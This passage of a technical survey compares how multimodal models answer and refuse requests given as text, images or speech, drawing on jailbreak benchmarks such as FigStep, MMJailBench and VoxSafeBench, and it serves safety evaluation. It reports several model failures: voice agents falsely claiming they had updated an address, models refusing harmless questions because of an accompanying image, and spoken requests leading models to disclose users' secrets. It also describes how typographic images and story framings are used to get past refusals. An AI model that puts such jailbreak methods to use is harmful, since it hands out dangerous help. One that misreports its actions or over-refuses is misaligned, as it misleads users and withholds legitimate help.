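Audio adds another difficulty, because many sounds aren't speech. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on content such as a barking dog, which can appear as a photograph, a recording or the words "dog barking". Each of its 10,220 multiple-choice items has a question in one modality and four options in another. Each item appears in all six combinations of text, images and audio, for a total of 61,320 questions. The items cover perception, spatial and temporal reasoning, language and general knowledge.

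The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, got 70.6% right on average. It scored 88.6% when the question was visual and the options were text, 71.0% when the question was audio and the options were text, and only 58.9% when it had to match audio to visual options. People averaged 91.5%. Their scores also varied across the six combinations, from 86.4% to 95.6%, but far less than the model's.

Wang and colleagues compare two modalities by swapping one for the other, first in the question and then in the options, while keeping everything else the same. They then add the two changes in accuracy, which is how they get −49 for audio against text. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 24 points on average when audio replaced text, about 17 when audio replaced images or video, and about 8 when images or video replaced text.

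Scores also depend on which modality is used for the question and which for the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher with a visual question and text options than with a text question and visual options, and for Qwen2.5-Omni the difference was about 17 points. A tester who puts images only in questions would miss this gap, though it may partly reflect the task, since choosing between four images is different from describing one.

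Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, later counted actual disagreements on two parts of XModBench. They gave three open models the same items as audio and as images, with the same text options. On 1,350 general knowledge items, such as recognising a singer or a film, the two answers differed 23% of the time for Qwen2.5-Omni, 36% for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 61% for Gemma-4-E4B. On 465 spatial items, the rates were between 54% and 70%. Two random guesses would differ 75% of the time, so a model's answer to one version of a spatial item was of little use for predicting its answer to the other.

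XModBench mostly measures how well models recognise the same thing in different modalities, so these rates don't show that the models treat identical information inconsistently. For example, a portrait and a song may both identify a singer, but a model can recognise the face and not the voice. The rates are a poor estimate of how often a model's answers differ between a typed sentence and a recording of it, but a useful warning for anyone comparing a video's sound with its picture.

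### Spoken questions in eight languages

*CCFQA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler case, in which the typed and spoken questions use the same words. Native speakers of eight languages recorded 1,800 factual questions in each language. The study then compared answers to the typed and spoken versions, using another model to judge whether each answer was right.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, released in 2025, did almost as well with speech as with text in its stronger languages. It got 60.3% right with text and 58.5% with speech in English, and 53.2% and 53.5% in Mandarin. With speech, its accuracy fell from 39.7% to 25.7% in French and from 19.9% to 11.5% in Korean. GPT-4o-mini got 82.0% right with text in English, and its audio version got 74.7% with speech, but in Cantonese the scores were 59.0% and 17.8%. The GPT-4o-mini comparison isolates the effect of speech less well because the text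 and audio versions are separate models.

Some of the loss may come from names that are hard to recognise in speech. When Du and colleagues transcribed the recordings with the speech recogniser Whisper, the word error rate was 3.2% in English, 13.8% in French and 18.2% in Russian. They attribute the higher rates mainly to proper nouns, which factual questions often depend on.

CCFQA's "cross-modal consistency" score is the ratio of a model's lower average accuracy to its higher one across text and speech, not the share of questions with matching answers. A model could score 100% while getting completely different questions right in each form. The ratio also hides which form was better. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scores 56.5% because it got only 11.8% right with text and 20.9% with speech, though a reader might assume speech was the weaker form. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's published score is 90.3%, but the accuracies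 in the same paper give about 87%.

Scores also depend on the marking method. Qwen2-Audio scored 17.7 on typed Mandarin questions when Du and colleagues measured word overlap with the reference answer, but the judging model accepted 40.5% of its answers. A consistency check that compares open-ended answers word for word would count a short answer and a long explanation as a disagreement, even if both were right.

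### Voice agents on whole tasks

The gap between text and speech is much larger when a model has to finish a task over a whole conversation. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 customer service tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. A simulated customer speaks to the agent in a synthetic voice, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and gives the customer the required information.

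In typed conversations, GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of the tasks and the older GPT-4.1 completed 54%. The voice agents date from December 2025 to February 2026. With clean speech and no interruptions, OpenAI's agent completed 49% of the tasks, Google's 31% and xAI's 51%. With accents, noise and interruptions, these rates fell to 35%, 26% and 38%.

The drop from 85% combines the effect of speech with differences between the text and voice models. GPT-5 can reason at length before replying, while a voice agent has to reply without a long pause. OpenAI's voice agent completed 71% of retail tasks with clean speech, not far below GPT-4.1's 76% with text. Newer voice models may have narrowed the gap further.

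Ray and colleagues found that mishearing explained only some of the voice agents' failures. They examined 43 failed conversations on tasks that text models could do but most voice agents could not, even with clean speech, and blamed the agent for 34. These included 13 errors of logic, 10 errors of transcription and 6 cases where the agent made something up, such as saying it had updated an address when it had not. Agents often got stuck at the identity check because they misheard a name or email address, even when the customer spelled it out.

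One misheard letter at the start can make the rest of two otherwise matched conversations completely different. For a detector, comparing the agent's response to each request is more useful than comparing whether it completed the task.

### How much disagreement a detector must tolerate

Some disagreement would occur even without a change of modality. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) repeated the same prompts and found that the chosen answer varied on 6.4% to 21.2% of questions, depending on the test and on whether the model ran in a chat app or through an API, with or without web search. The highest rates were on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias.

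Harmless disagreement should occur on up to about 4% of questions when the printed text is clean, the questions are easy and the model is strong, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. For the best small models of 2025, which had little or no built-in reasoning, the rate across three forms was about 9% on average and about 15% on MMLU. Poor images and extra variants raise it to around a third.

The tolerance has to be much higher for natural images and sounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracies on XModBench imply that it changed its answers on at least 18% of items when audio replaced a visual question, and the open models that Cho and Park tested changed their answers on 23% to 70%. At those rates, a different answer is almost no evidence of tampering.

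None of these figures can serve as a general threshold, because they come from test questions with one right answer. Real users also ask for advice, summaries and opinions, for which two good answers may differ. Before using a detector, an operator should measure disagreement on harmless inputs, including those the model misreads, with the same model, task, language and type of recording or image that the detector will handle. The operator should repeat this when the model changes, since a limit that suited GPT-4o-mini would be far too loose for GPT-5.1.

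## Comparing refusals of written and image-rendered requests

A model that refuses a typed request for harmful help should also refuse an image of the same words. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers repeatedly found vision-language models that did not. Two examples are FigStep, an attack that first appeared in 2023, and the benchmark MM-SafetyBench. Both used typographic images, which convey their content through written words, to get models to comply with requests they would normally refuse as text.

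The success of these older attacks now depends heavily on the model. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried FigStep with 313 harmful requests. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced harmful help, was 0% on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma 3 4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. GLM gave harmful help for only 8.6% of the same requests when they were typed. The image may not explain all of this difference, because FigStep also changes the text that the user types.

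### Ten models, eight image conditions and three queries

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VISAFE-EVAL, a benchmark designed to separate the effect of the image from the effect of the typed text. It combines each of 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions and three typed queries, which gives about 11,300 test items for each of ten open models. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal.

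The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photo, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written in plain, handwritten or poster lettering. The typed query was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a fixed neutral instruction to work from the image.

Varying the image alongside a typed harmful request tests whether an image can weaken a refusal that the text would otherwise trigger. The image usually had little effect, and five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the requests in every image condition. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's refusal rate fell from 79.2% with no image to 67.8% when the image repeated the request. But a blank image alone lowered it to 71.8%, so most of the drop came from adding any image at all. A blank image had the opposite effect on Qwen3-VL-2B, whose refusal rate rose from 85.6% to 95.6%.

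Pairing a harmless typed question with different images tests whether a model refuses because of what the image contains. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 0.9% of these questions with a blank image, 8.8% with a harmless photo and 54.5% with an image of a harmful request. These refusals were unnecessary because the user had asked only the harmless question. Qwen3.5-9B refused at about the same rate with a written harmful request (10.6%) as with a harmless photo (10.8%).

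The neutral query is the most relevant to typographic images because the harmful request appears only in the image, not in the query. The table compares refusal rates for typed requests with those for images under the neutral query.

| Model | Typed request, no image (%) | Request written in image (%) | Change (points) | Harmful picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | +0.4 | 93.4 |
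| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | +5.0 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | −0.2 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | −1.9 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | −4.6 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | −3.1 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | −3.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | −11.9 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | −13.3 | 56.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | −17.5 | 10.4 |

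The ten models refused 61.7% to 100% of the requests written in images. Putting a request in an image lowered refusals by about 5 percentage points on average, but the change was negligible for some models and large for others. All ten refused written requests more often than harmful pictures. Li and colleagues link this difference to internal refusal mechanisms that respond mainly to text. The comparison with pictures is loose because a picture may not convey what the written request asks for.

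As with the accuracies in *TokenSwap*, these compliance rates only set limits on how often a model treated the two forms of a request differently. Qwen3-VL-32B complied with 2.2% of the typed requests and 2.4% of the image-rendered ones, so it treated at most 4.6% of requests differently. For GLM, the share could be anywhere from 17.5% to 59.1%.

VISAFE-EVAL doesn't use strict matched pairs. When the request moves from text to an image, the typed query also changes to a neutral one, which might itself make a model more or less willing to help. Selection may also exaggerate the drop in refusals. Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as text, so the refusal rate for typed requests started high and had little room to rise.

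Misreading could instead make a model look safer than it was. The judge counted generic non-answers as refusals, which would include vague replies from a model that had misread the request. Li and colleagues report no check that each model could read the images.

### The same jailbreak as text and as an image

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, came closer to true matched pairs by giving models the same instruction both as typed text and in an image. They combined 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request and five kinds of accompanying visual context. They tested 16 models on each combination in both forms, for a total of 16,320 items.

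The typed versions succeeded 50.7% of the time and the image versions 40.6%. This reverses the pattern from 2023 to 2025. Misreading explains only part of the gap. A judging model found that models had misunderstood 0.4% of the typed versions and 4.1% of the image versions. Without those responses, the success rates were 50.9% for typed versions and 42.3% for image versions.

Wang and colleagues removed responses in which the model misunderstood the request, but did so separately for the typed and image versions, so the remaining responses no longer cover exactly the same requests. Dropping both versions whenever the model misunderstands either would be better. But even if every misread image belonged to a pair whose typed version succeeded, the gap would still be about 6 points.

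Every request in MMJailBench has a jailbreak framing, so the result doesn't show that models refuse plain requests more often when the requests are in images. The framing is a set of instructions, and *Render Before Reading* suggests that models may follow instructions in an image less closely. An image could then weaken both the refusal and the jailbreak, and the net effect would depend on the model.

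The gap varies greatly between models, from 0.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 50.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. A gap that is small in points can still be large in relative terms. GPT-5's gap was 3.6 points, but its average success rate was 2.2%, which implies roughly 4% in one form and 0.4% in the other.

Wang and colleagues give the size of each model's gap but not its direction, which can be worked out for some models from the averages. The 16 gaps add up to 212.5 points if direction is ignored, while the average difference of 10.1 points in favour of text gives a net total of about 162. Gaps in favour of images therefore total only about 25 points. The gaps for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, Kimi K2.5 (34.6) and Gemini 3 Flash (34.3) are each larger than that, so the typed version must have worked better on all three. The image version must have worked better on at least two other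 models.

### When framing looks like modality

In MMJailBench, framing had a much larger effect than the choice between text and image. Success rates differed by more than 40 points between the most and least effective framings. If a test changes both the framing and the modality, an effect of the framing can therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the image.

In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) found that short picture stories containing a harmful request often got models to comply. They then gave three small open models the same stories as text only, for a direct comparison. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests for which at least one of up to five versions succeeded.

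| Model | No story (%) | Story as text (%) | Story as pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0 | 65.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

Compared with the same story as text, pictures raised the attack's success rate by 2.5 points for Qwen and 20.5 for Llama, and lowered it by 7 for Gemma. Without the middle column, pictures would seem to add 75.5 points for Qwen, 47 for Llama and 46 for Gemma. The story accounts for nearly all of that effect for Qwen and more than all of it for Gemma, while for Llama the pictures also matter.

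Tan and colleagues also ran a comparison that is closer to a matched pair for plain requests. They gave 20 models the 200 requests as typed text, then wrote the same words over each of three unrelated pictures and asked the models to respond to the text in the image. Most models gave harmful help less often for the image versions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate fell from 29.0% for typed requests to between 8.0% and 10.5% for the image versions, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 10.5% to between 14.5% and 18.0%.

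Both versions in each pair make the same request, but the image version adds a background picture and a typed instruction. Tan and colleagues standardised the lettering for readability, but a lower success rate could still be partly due to misreading. It could also reflect general caution, since several models also refused harmless requests more often in this form.

### What a controlled test of images found

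If typographic images don't reliably weaken refusals, something else about the successful attack images must matter. Chen and colleagues investigated this by varying the image while keeping the harmful request identical.

In the first control, a typed request with no image succeeded between 0.3% and 8.6% of the time across five models. The second control added a harmless, unrelated photo, and the range was 0% to 10.9%, so the mere presence of an image had little effect. Images from published attacks raised the success rate much more on some models. On GPT-4o, for example, one attack succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the typed request alone and 0% with an unrelated photo.

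Chen and colleagues then investigated which property of the attack images was responsible. One theory was that visually complex images distract a model from the harm in a request, and in the researchers' early tests, attack success on Gemma 3 4B rose by 46 points as they divided the image into more parts. But the images with fewer parts did not contain the text of the request, while the most complex ones did, so the increase may have come from the visible text rather than the complexity.

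The researchers ran a new test that kept the text visible and varied only the number of different pictures around it. With one, three and nine pictures, success on Gemma was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a small rise that could easily be due to chance. These results rule out a large effect of varied pictures in these two models. However, the researchers did not repeat the original test with the request visible in every image, so it remains open how many parts matter.

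Whether the pictures were related to the request had the clearest effect. On Qwen3-VL-8B, success fell by 11.9 points when Chen and colleagues replaced related pictures with similar ones made for other requests. The other four models showed no statistically significant effect, and Claude's result was hard to interpret because its API intercepted many of the requests.

Wang and colleagues also found that the meaning of an accompanying image matters more than its presence. Images that gave a request a relevant context raised success by 8 to 13 points compared with no image, while blank, noisy and nature images raised it by at most about 2 points.

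Smaller details of an image can matter too. Two versions of one attack image that differed mainly in padding and borders succeeded 60% and 41% of the time on Gemma 3 4B. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once per request, so the exact difference is uncertain. But the measured 19-point difference is larger than most text-image gaps in VISAFE-EVAL, which is another reason to test several layouts.

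### Results for deployed systems

Evaluations of commercial models usually report text and image results separately and use different requests for each. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on all 5,040 MM-SafetyBench items. The safe rate, which counts both refusals and harmless answers, was 94.8% for GPT-5.2, 90.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 89.9% for Qwen3-VL, 85.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 78.8% for Doubao 1.8. MM-SafetyBench is no longer a serious problem for the strongest of these models, but a newer and harder set of image attacks lowered the safe rate to 61.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41.7% for Doubao 1.8.

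In the same evaluation, every model looked safer against attacks with images than against attacks in text. GPT-5.2's average safe rate was 97.2% with images and 54.3% with text. But Ma and colleagues used different attacks and requests for each, and used only ready-made examples for images. The difference may be due more to the strength of the attacks than to how the models handle images.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, a safety report published in May 2026, has the same limitation. When given disallowed combinations of text and images, the model avoided unsafe output in 97.9% of cases for hate, 96.9% for extremism, 98.2% for self-harm and 99.0% for erotic content. The corresponding text scores were lower, at 82.7% for hate, 94.3% for extremism and 87.8% for self-harm. However, OpenAI built the text test around cases that its existing models had handled poorly, so the scores don't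 show that images make the model safer.

The scores also aren't refusal rates, because a model can avoid unsafe output by giving a safe answer or by misunderstanding the image. The card uses the exact paired McNemar test to compare new and old models on the same text prompts. The same test could compare typed and image versions of the same request, and publishing the results would make system cards much more informative about consistency.

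### Designing a fair comparison

None of these tests pairs plain requests that differ only in modality. To make such pairs, a tester should type the same instruction in both versions, as with ordinary questions, and put a blank image beside the typed request. Any difference should then come from moving the request into the image. The tester can also run the typed request with no image to measure the effect of adding one. If the image version includes a story or other framing, the text version should include it too.

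Besides requests that models already refuse as text, the test set should include some that they refuse only part of the time, so that the refusal rate can rise or fall when the requests are rendered as images. It should also include harmless requests on similar topics, because otherwise a model that refuses everything in an image would get a perfect score.

Checking whether a model can read an image-rendered request is harder when the request is harmful, because the model may refuse to transcribe it. A refusal doesn't show whether the model read the words correctly or just reacted to one alarming term. One solution is to test transcription on harmless sentences with the same length, lettering and layout. The tester can then drop the styles that the model misreads.

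The scoring should separate refusals, harmful help, harmless answers and misunderstandings. It should also record when a filter outside the model blocks a request, because counting these blocks as refusals would attribute the filter's behaviour to the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the API intercepted all 313 requests in one image condition, 41.5% in another and 4.2% in a third.

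Automated judges add their own errors. Chen and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, and switching to a different judge changed some success rates by up to 18 points. The same judge should score both versions of a request without knowing which one the model received, and people should check a sample of the scores for each version.

The number of requests also matters. Suppose a model refuses 7% of requests only as text and 2% only as images, a net gap of 5 points. With 100 requests, those counts are 7 and 2, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 500 requests, the counts are 35 and 10, and the p-value is well below 0.001. Detecting a gap as small as those in most of the VISAFE-EVAL models therefore requires several hundred requests, and more if the results are broken down by type of harm.

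## Comparing refusals of written and spoken requests

OpenAI compared refusals of typed and spoken requests when it released GPT-4o in 2024. According to the system card, the model avoided unsafe output in 95% of the tests with text and 93% with audio. It avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% with text and 82% with audio.

Documentation for newer voice models is limited. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, checked the published documents for 38 models that follow spoken instructions. The documents for only 11 models reported both a safety evaluation and the languages it covered, and nearly all of those evaluations were in English only. Most of the recent evidence comes from academic benchmarks, whose results seem to conflict on whether speech weakens refusals.

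### The same request, typed and spoken

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models, two of them both with and without step-by-step thinking, on 26,372 items in English and Chinese. In the first part of the benchmark, the risk is in the words themselves. Each item comes as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as "diverse" speech with varied accents, ages and emotions, sometimes over background noise. A response counts as a refusal if it declines or steers the user to safe help without giving harmful details.

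The table shows English results for typed requests and clean speech. The last two columns show how often a model repeated a credential, such as a password or card number, when the user asked it to repeat, format, check or save one. The table omits GPT-4o's audio model because it had no text-only results.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, typed (%) | Spoken (%) | Credentials repeated, typed (%) | Spoken (%) |
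|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 55.1 | 62.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 81.1 | 82.1 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 | 95.3 | 88.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 69.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 | 98.4 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 66.8 | 88.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 19.4 | 81.1 |

Speaking a request instead of typing it changed the open-weight models' refusal rates by at most 1 percentage point. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for spoken requests. But in Chinese, Gemini 3 Flash refused spoken requests less often than typed ones. It refused 89.1% of typed requests, 88.1% of requests in clean speech and 84.7% of requests in diverse speech.

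As with images, average refusal rates give only a range for the share of requests whose written and spoken versions a model treated differently. For Qwen3-Omni in English, that share is between 0.2% and 3.8%. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is between 9.6% and 25.4%, so even a model that is safer with speech can be quite inconsistent.

Jailbreaks also tended to work less well in speech. In 13 of 14 comparisons, covering seven model variants and two languages, models refused spoken single-turn jailbreaks more often than typed ones. In English, Gemini 3 Flash refused 17.4% of typed jailbreaks and 47.7% of spoken ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that models lean more toward helpfulness with text and give longer, more detailed answers. Another possible explanation is that some jailbreaks lose part of their effect when read aloud, much as an image can weaken the framing of a typed jailbreak.

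Wang and colleagues conclude that models protect credentials less well when requests are spoken, but their results show this clearly only for the two Gemini models. Averaged over both languages, all five open-weight variants repeated credentials slightly less often with speech, by 3 to 7 points. Repeating a number that the user has just dictated also may not be a failure, since a caller may want it read back. The Gemini results still show a large inconsistency, because the written and spoken requests were the same.

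There is stronger evidence of a problem with other secrets, such as a health condition or a confidential work matter, which the user asked the model to write up or pass on. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 8.0% of typed cases and 37.3% of spoken ones, and Gemini 3 Flash in 38.8% and 69.2%. Failure to recognise sensitive information can't explain much of this. When asked directly, Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of the spoken English credentials as sensitive, yet it repeated 88.8% of them. In speech, the Gemini models were therefore mostly more careful with harmful requests but much less careful with private information, a difference that a single safety score would hide.

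Fairness also differed between typed and spoken questions. The models were asked to choose between two candidates who differed only in a label such as gender or race, and the fair response was to stay neutral. The Gemini models did so 4 to 25 percentage points less often with speech than with text. In English, Kimi-Audio stayed neutral more often with speech, on 37.2% of spoken questions about competence compared with 2.1% of typed ones.

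### Adding silence and noise

Savoldi and colleagues used real voices in their benchmark, RedVox, which covers English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Fifty-two researchers volunteered to write and record harmful requests, and 26 of them agreed to release their data. Of the 3,414 released entries, 69% concern harmful activities and 31% concern stereotypes.

In the speech condition, a volunteer speaks the harmful part of the request and types a short follow-up. For example, the volunteer says that women are less logical than men, then types a question asking whether this is true. In three control conditions, the whole request is typed and comes with six seconds of silence, background noise or babble. A final condition has only the typed request.

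A recording of silence or noise can accompany a typed request as a control, just as a blank image can. If a model becomes less safe when a silent recording is added, speech can't be the cause, because the harmful words were typed. Comparing noise with silence then shows whether sound makes a further difference.

To separate the effects of input type, language and model, Savoldi and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression. If p is the probability of an unsafe or controversial response, the model is:

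log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + model + language + input type + type of harm + item + speaker

The first five terms are fixed effects, which estimate average differences. The last two are random effects, which account for some requests being more likely to get a bad response in any modality, and for possible differences between speakers. Without them, the analysis would treat repeated tests of the same request as independent evidence.

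The regression gives odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds to about 0.22, which is a probability of about 18%, not 20%.

The odds ratio for a bad response to typed requests alone, relative to speech, was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.42), so speech multiplied the odds by about 2.6. A request with a 10% chance of a bad response when typed would have about a 23% chance when spoken. Adding silence to a typed request multiplied the odds by about 1.7, noise by 1.6 and babble by 1.5.

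On the regression's log scale, the silent recording accounts for more than half of the difference between typed and spoken requests. Speech may not explain all of the rest, because the spoken version also splits the request into a recording and a typed follow-up. Savoldi and colleagues chose this format because models often understand fully spoken instructions less well. The format makes their results a poor guide to entirely spoken requests.

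These averages hide large differences between models. Speech and other audio had the strongest effects on Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral, both open-weight models. Voxtral's rate of unsafe or controversial responses rose by up to 20 points when a typed request came with non-speech audio. The effect on the closed Gemini 3.1 models was not significantly larger than on GPT-realtime-2, OpenAI's newer voice model, but audio may still have affected any of the three.

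The open-weight model Qwen3-Omni is an exception to the divide between open and closed models. Across the conditions with audio, 10.9% of its responses were unsafe or controversial, compared with 12.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 16.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was also the only open-weight model that did not become less safe with most kinds of audio.

RedVox also measures whether responses are "controversial" or unsafe, rather than whether the model refuses. Controversial responses include borderline ones, such as partly agreeing with a positive stereotype, and they outnumbered fully unsafe ones for nearly every model. The odds ratios count both kinds the same, although an increase in controversial responses is less serious than an increase in harmful instructions.

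### Checking that the model understood

GPT-realtime-2 gave fully unsafe responses to only 1.1% of the requests in RedVox, the lowest rate of the eight models. But another 9.9% of its responses were harmless only because it misunderstood the request. Counting these responses as safe raises the model's safety score for failing to understand requests.

In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) score only responses to requests that the model understood. Their refusal rate is the share of understood requests that the model refused. They calculate the attack success rate the same way.

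Suppose a model understands all 100 typed requests, refuses 50, gives harmful help with 10 and answers 40 harmlessly. It understands only 80 of the spoken versions, refusing 40, helping with 8 and answering 32 harmlessly, and gives irrelevant replies to the other 20. Without a comprehension filter, speech seems to lower refusals from 50% to 40% and harmful help from 10% to 8%. With the filter, which counts only the requests the model understood, both versions have a refusal rate of 50% and an attack success rate of 10%, so the model is just as safe with speech but understands fewer of the requests.

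Aloufi and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, with 1,400 harmful requests in text and in a single synthetic voice. Among spoken requests that the models understood, Qwen2-Audio refused 46% and gave harmful help with 11%, while Phi-4 refused 50% and helped with 10%. Safety performance was about 31% worse with speech than with text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse for Phi-4. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the gap for these models. The declines are relative, and the paper doesn't give the text rates, so the size of the gap in percentage points is unclear.

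The filter uses another model to judge comprehension from the response, and that model is instructed to count a refusal as understanding if it relates to the request. As with images, the tested model could therefore pass the filter by reacting to one alarming word without understanding the request.

*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether assistants for wearable cameras understand why a request is harmful, which is different from understanding the request itself. Each of the test's 2,902 items combines a short first-person video with a harmful query, available as both text and synthetic speech. In one example, the user asks the assistant to film a woman without her noticing.

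The main refusal results are for spoken queries, so they don't show whether the models would have responded more safely to typed ones. With spoken queries and written answers, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 15.9% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 to 86.6% for the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 57.7%.

Han and colleagues separately asked nine of the models what the user wanted to do, who might be harmed and how. The models refused 50.2% of the requests for which they identified both the intended action and the harm, compared with 24.4% of the rest. Gemini 3 Flash identified both for 70.7% of the requests but answered about half of those unsafely. VITA-1.5 refused 26.0% of requests, mostly without identifying both.

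A comprehension filter for a modality check should test only whether the model received the request correctly. If it also excluded requests whose harm the model failed to recognise, it would remove some of the safety failures the tester wants to measure.

### When the risk is in the voice

The second part of VoxSafeBench uses requests whose words are harmless on their own but which call for caution because of who is speaking, how they sound or what is audible around them. For instance, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. A transcript would omit this information, so Wang and colleagues compare the recording with a text version that describes the cue, for example by stating that the speaker is a child.

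The table shows how often two models mentioned the cue and either warned the user or declined. Both had a general reminder to consider the whole recording as well as the words.

| Cue | Gemini 3 Pro, heard (%) | Gemini 3 Pro, written (%) | Qwen3-Omni thinking, heard (%) | Qwen3-Omni thinking, written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 39.5 | 85.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Angry speaker | 16.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 |
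| Slurred speech | 76.1 | 92.0 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Child in background | 42.5 | 75.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 |
| Unsafe symbolic background | 50.9 | 85.0 | 13.8 | 48.5 |
| Bystanders near a private conversation | 94.3 | 100.0 | 50.3 | 72.0 |

The models often detected the cue without acting on it. When asked whether the speaker was a child, Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 83.1% of the time. The non-thinking version of Qwen3-Omni answered correctly 90.0% of the time but responded with appropriate caution to only 0.5% of the children's requests. For anger, the models also did poorly when the cue was written, so failure to detect it in speech was only part of the problem.

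This comparison changes more than modality, because a written statement that the speaker is a child also suggests that the fact is relevant, whereas a child's voice is one of many features of a recording. The scoring is also strict, since a cautious response gets no credit unless it mentions the cue. Still, the gap exposes a risk that a comparison of ordinary transcripts would miss.

Han and colleagues similarly found little difference when they gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the same harmful queries in five synthetic voices, including children's. Its unsafe response rate ranged from 68.3% to 72.1%, with no significant differences between voices. For queries that could harm the speaker, it responded no more safely to children's voices than to adults'.

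A voice product can also be less protective for reasons other than the voice it receives. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants an account of an injury after a fight and collected 30 responses in each condition. All 30 typed conversations with each assistant included advice to seek medical care. In the voice apps, the advice appeared in 25 conversations each for Claude and Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok. But every response included it when the researchers used the companies' APIs, sending Claude a transcript and acoustic measurements and the other assistants recordings.

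The APIs and apps used different model endpoints, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the drop, though it suggests that spoken input alone doesn't explain it. Testing a voice model through an API may miss changes that the app introduces. The result comes from one story and measures protective advice, not refusals, so the size of the drop may differ in other tests.

### Why the studies reach different results

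Much of the apparent disagreement about speech comes from differences in which models were tested. Studies of the same or closely related models often have similar results. Qwen3-Omni was nearly unaffected by speech in VoxSafeBench and only slightly affected by audio in RedVox. Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio became less safe in both RedVox and the tests by Aloufi and colleagues, although the two studies differ on which model was affected more. A tester therefore cannot assume that speech will have a particular effect on a new model's refusals.

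In RedVox, 5.1% of responses in English were fully unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages. Speech also had a larger effect on the odds in German, Italian and Spanish than in English, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. A model that passes a consistency check in English may still fail one in these languages.

Synthetic voices are probably not the main reason for the differences. Wang and colleagues had three adults re-record the scripts for several cues, and the average scores changed by at most 3.2 points. But they did not do this for children's voices, slurred speech or accents. They also removed clips that a speech recogniser transcribed poorly, including 9.2% of those in African English. Removing them makes the test a fairer measure of refusal but hides some problems real speakers would have.

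Definitions of refusal can make results look more different than they are. Aloufi and colleagues count only explicit refusals and found rates of about 50%, whereas Wang and colleagues also count harmless deflections and found rates of 92% to 99% in VoxSafeBench. Adding harmless answers to Aloufi and colleagues' counts raises their rates to about 88% for Qwen2-Audio and 90% for Phi-4. The requests differ as well. Gemini 3 Flash refused about 92% of the plain spoken requests in VoxSafeBench but only about 42% of the everyday requests in the wearable-assistant test.

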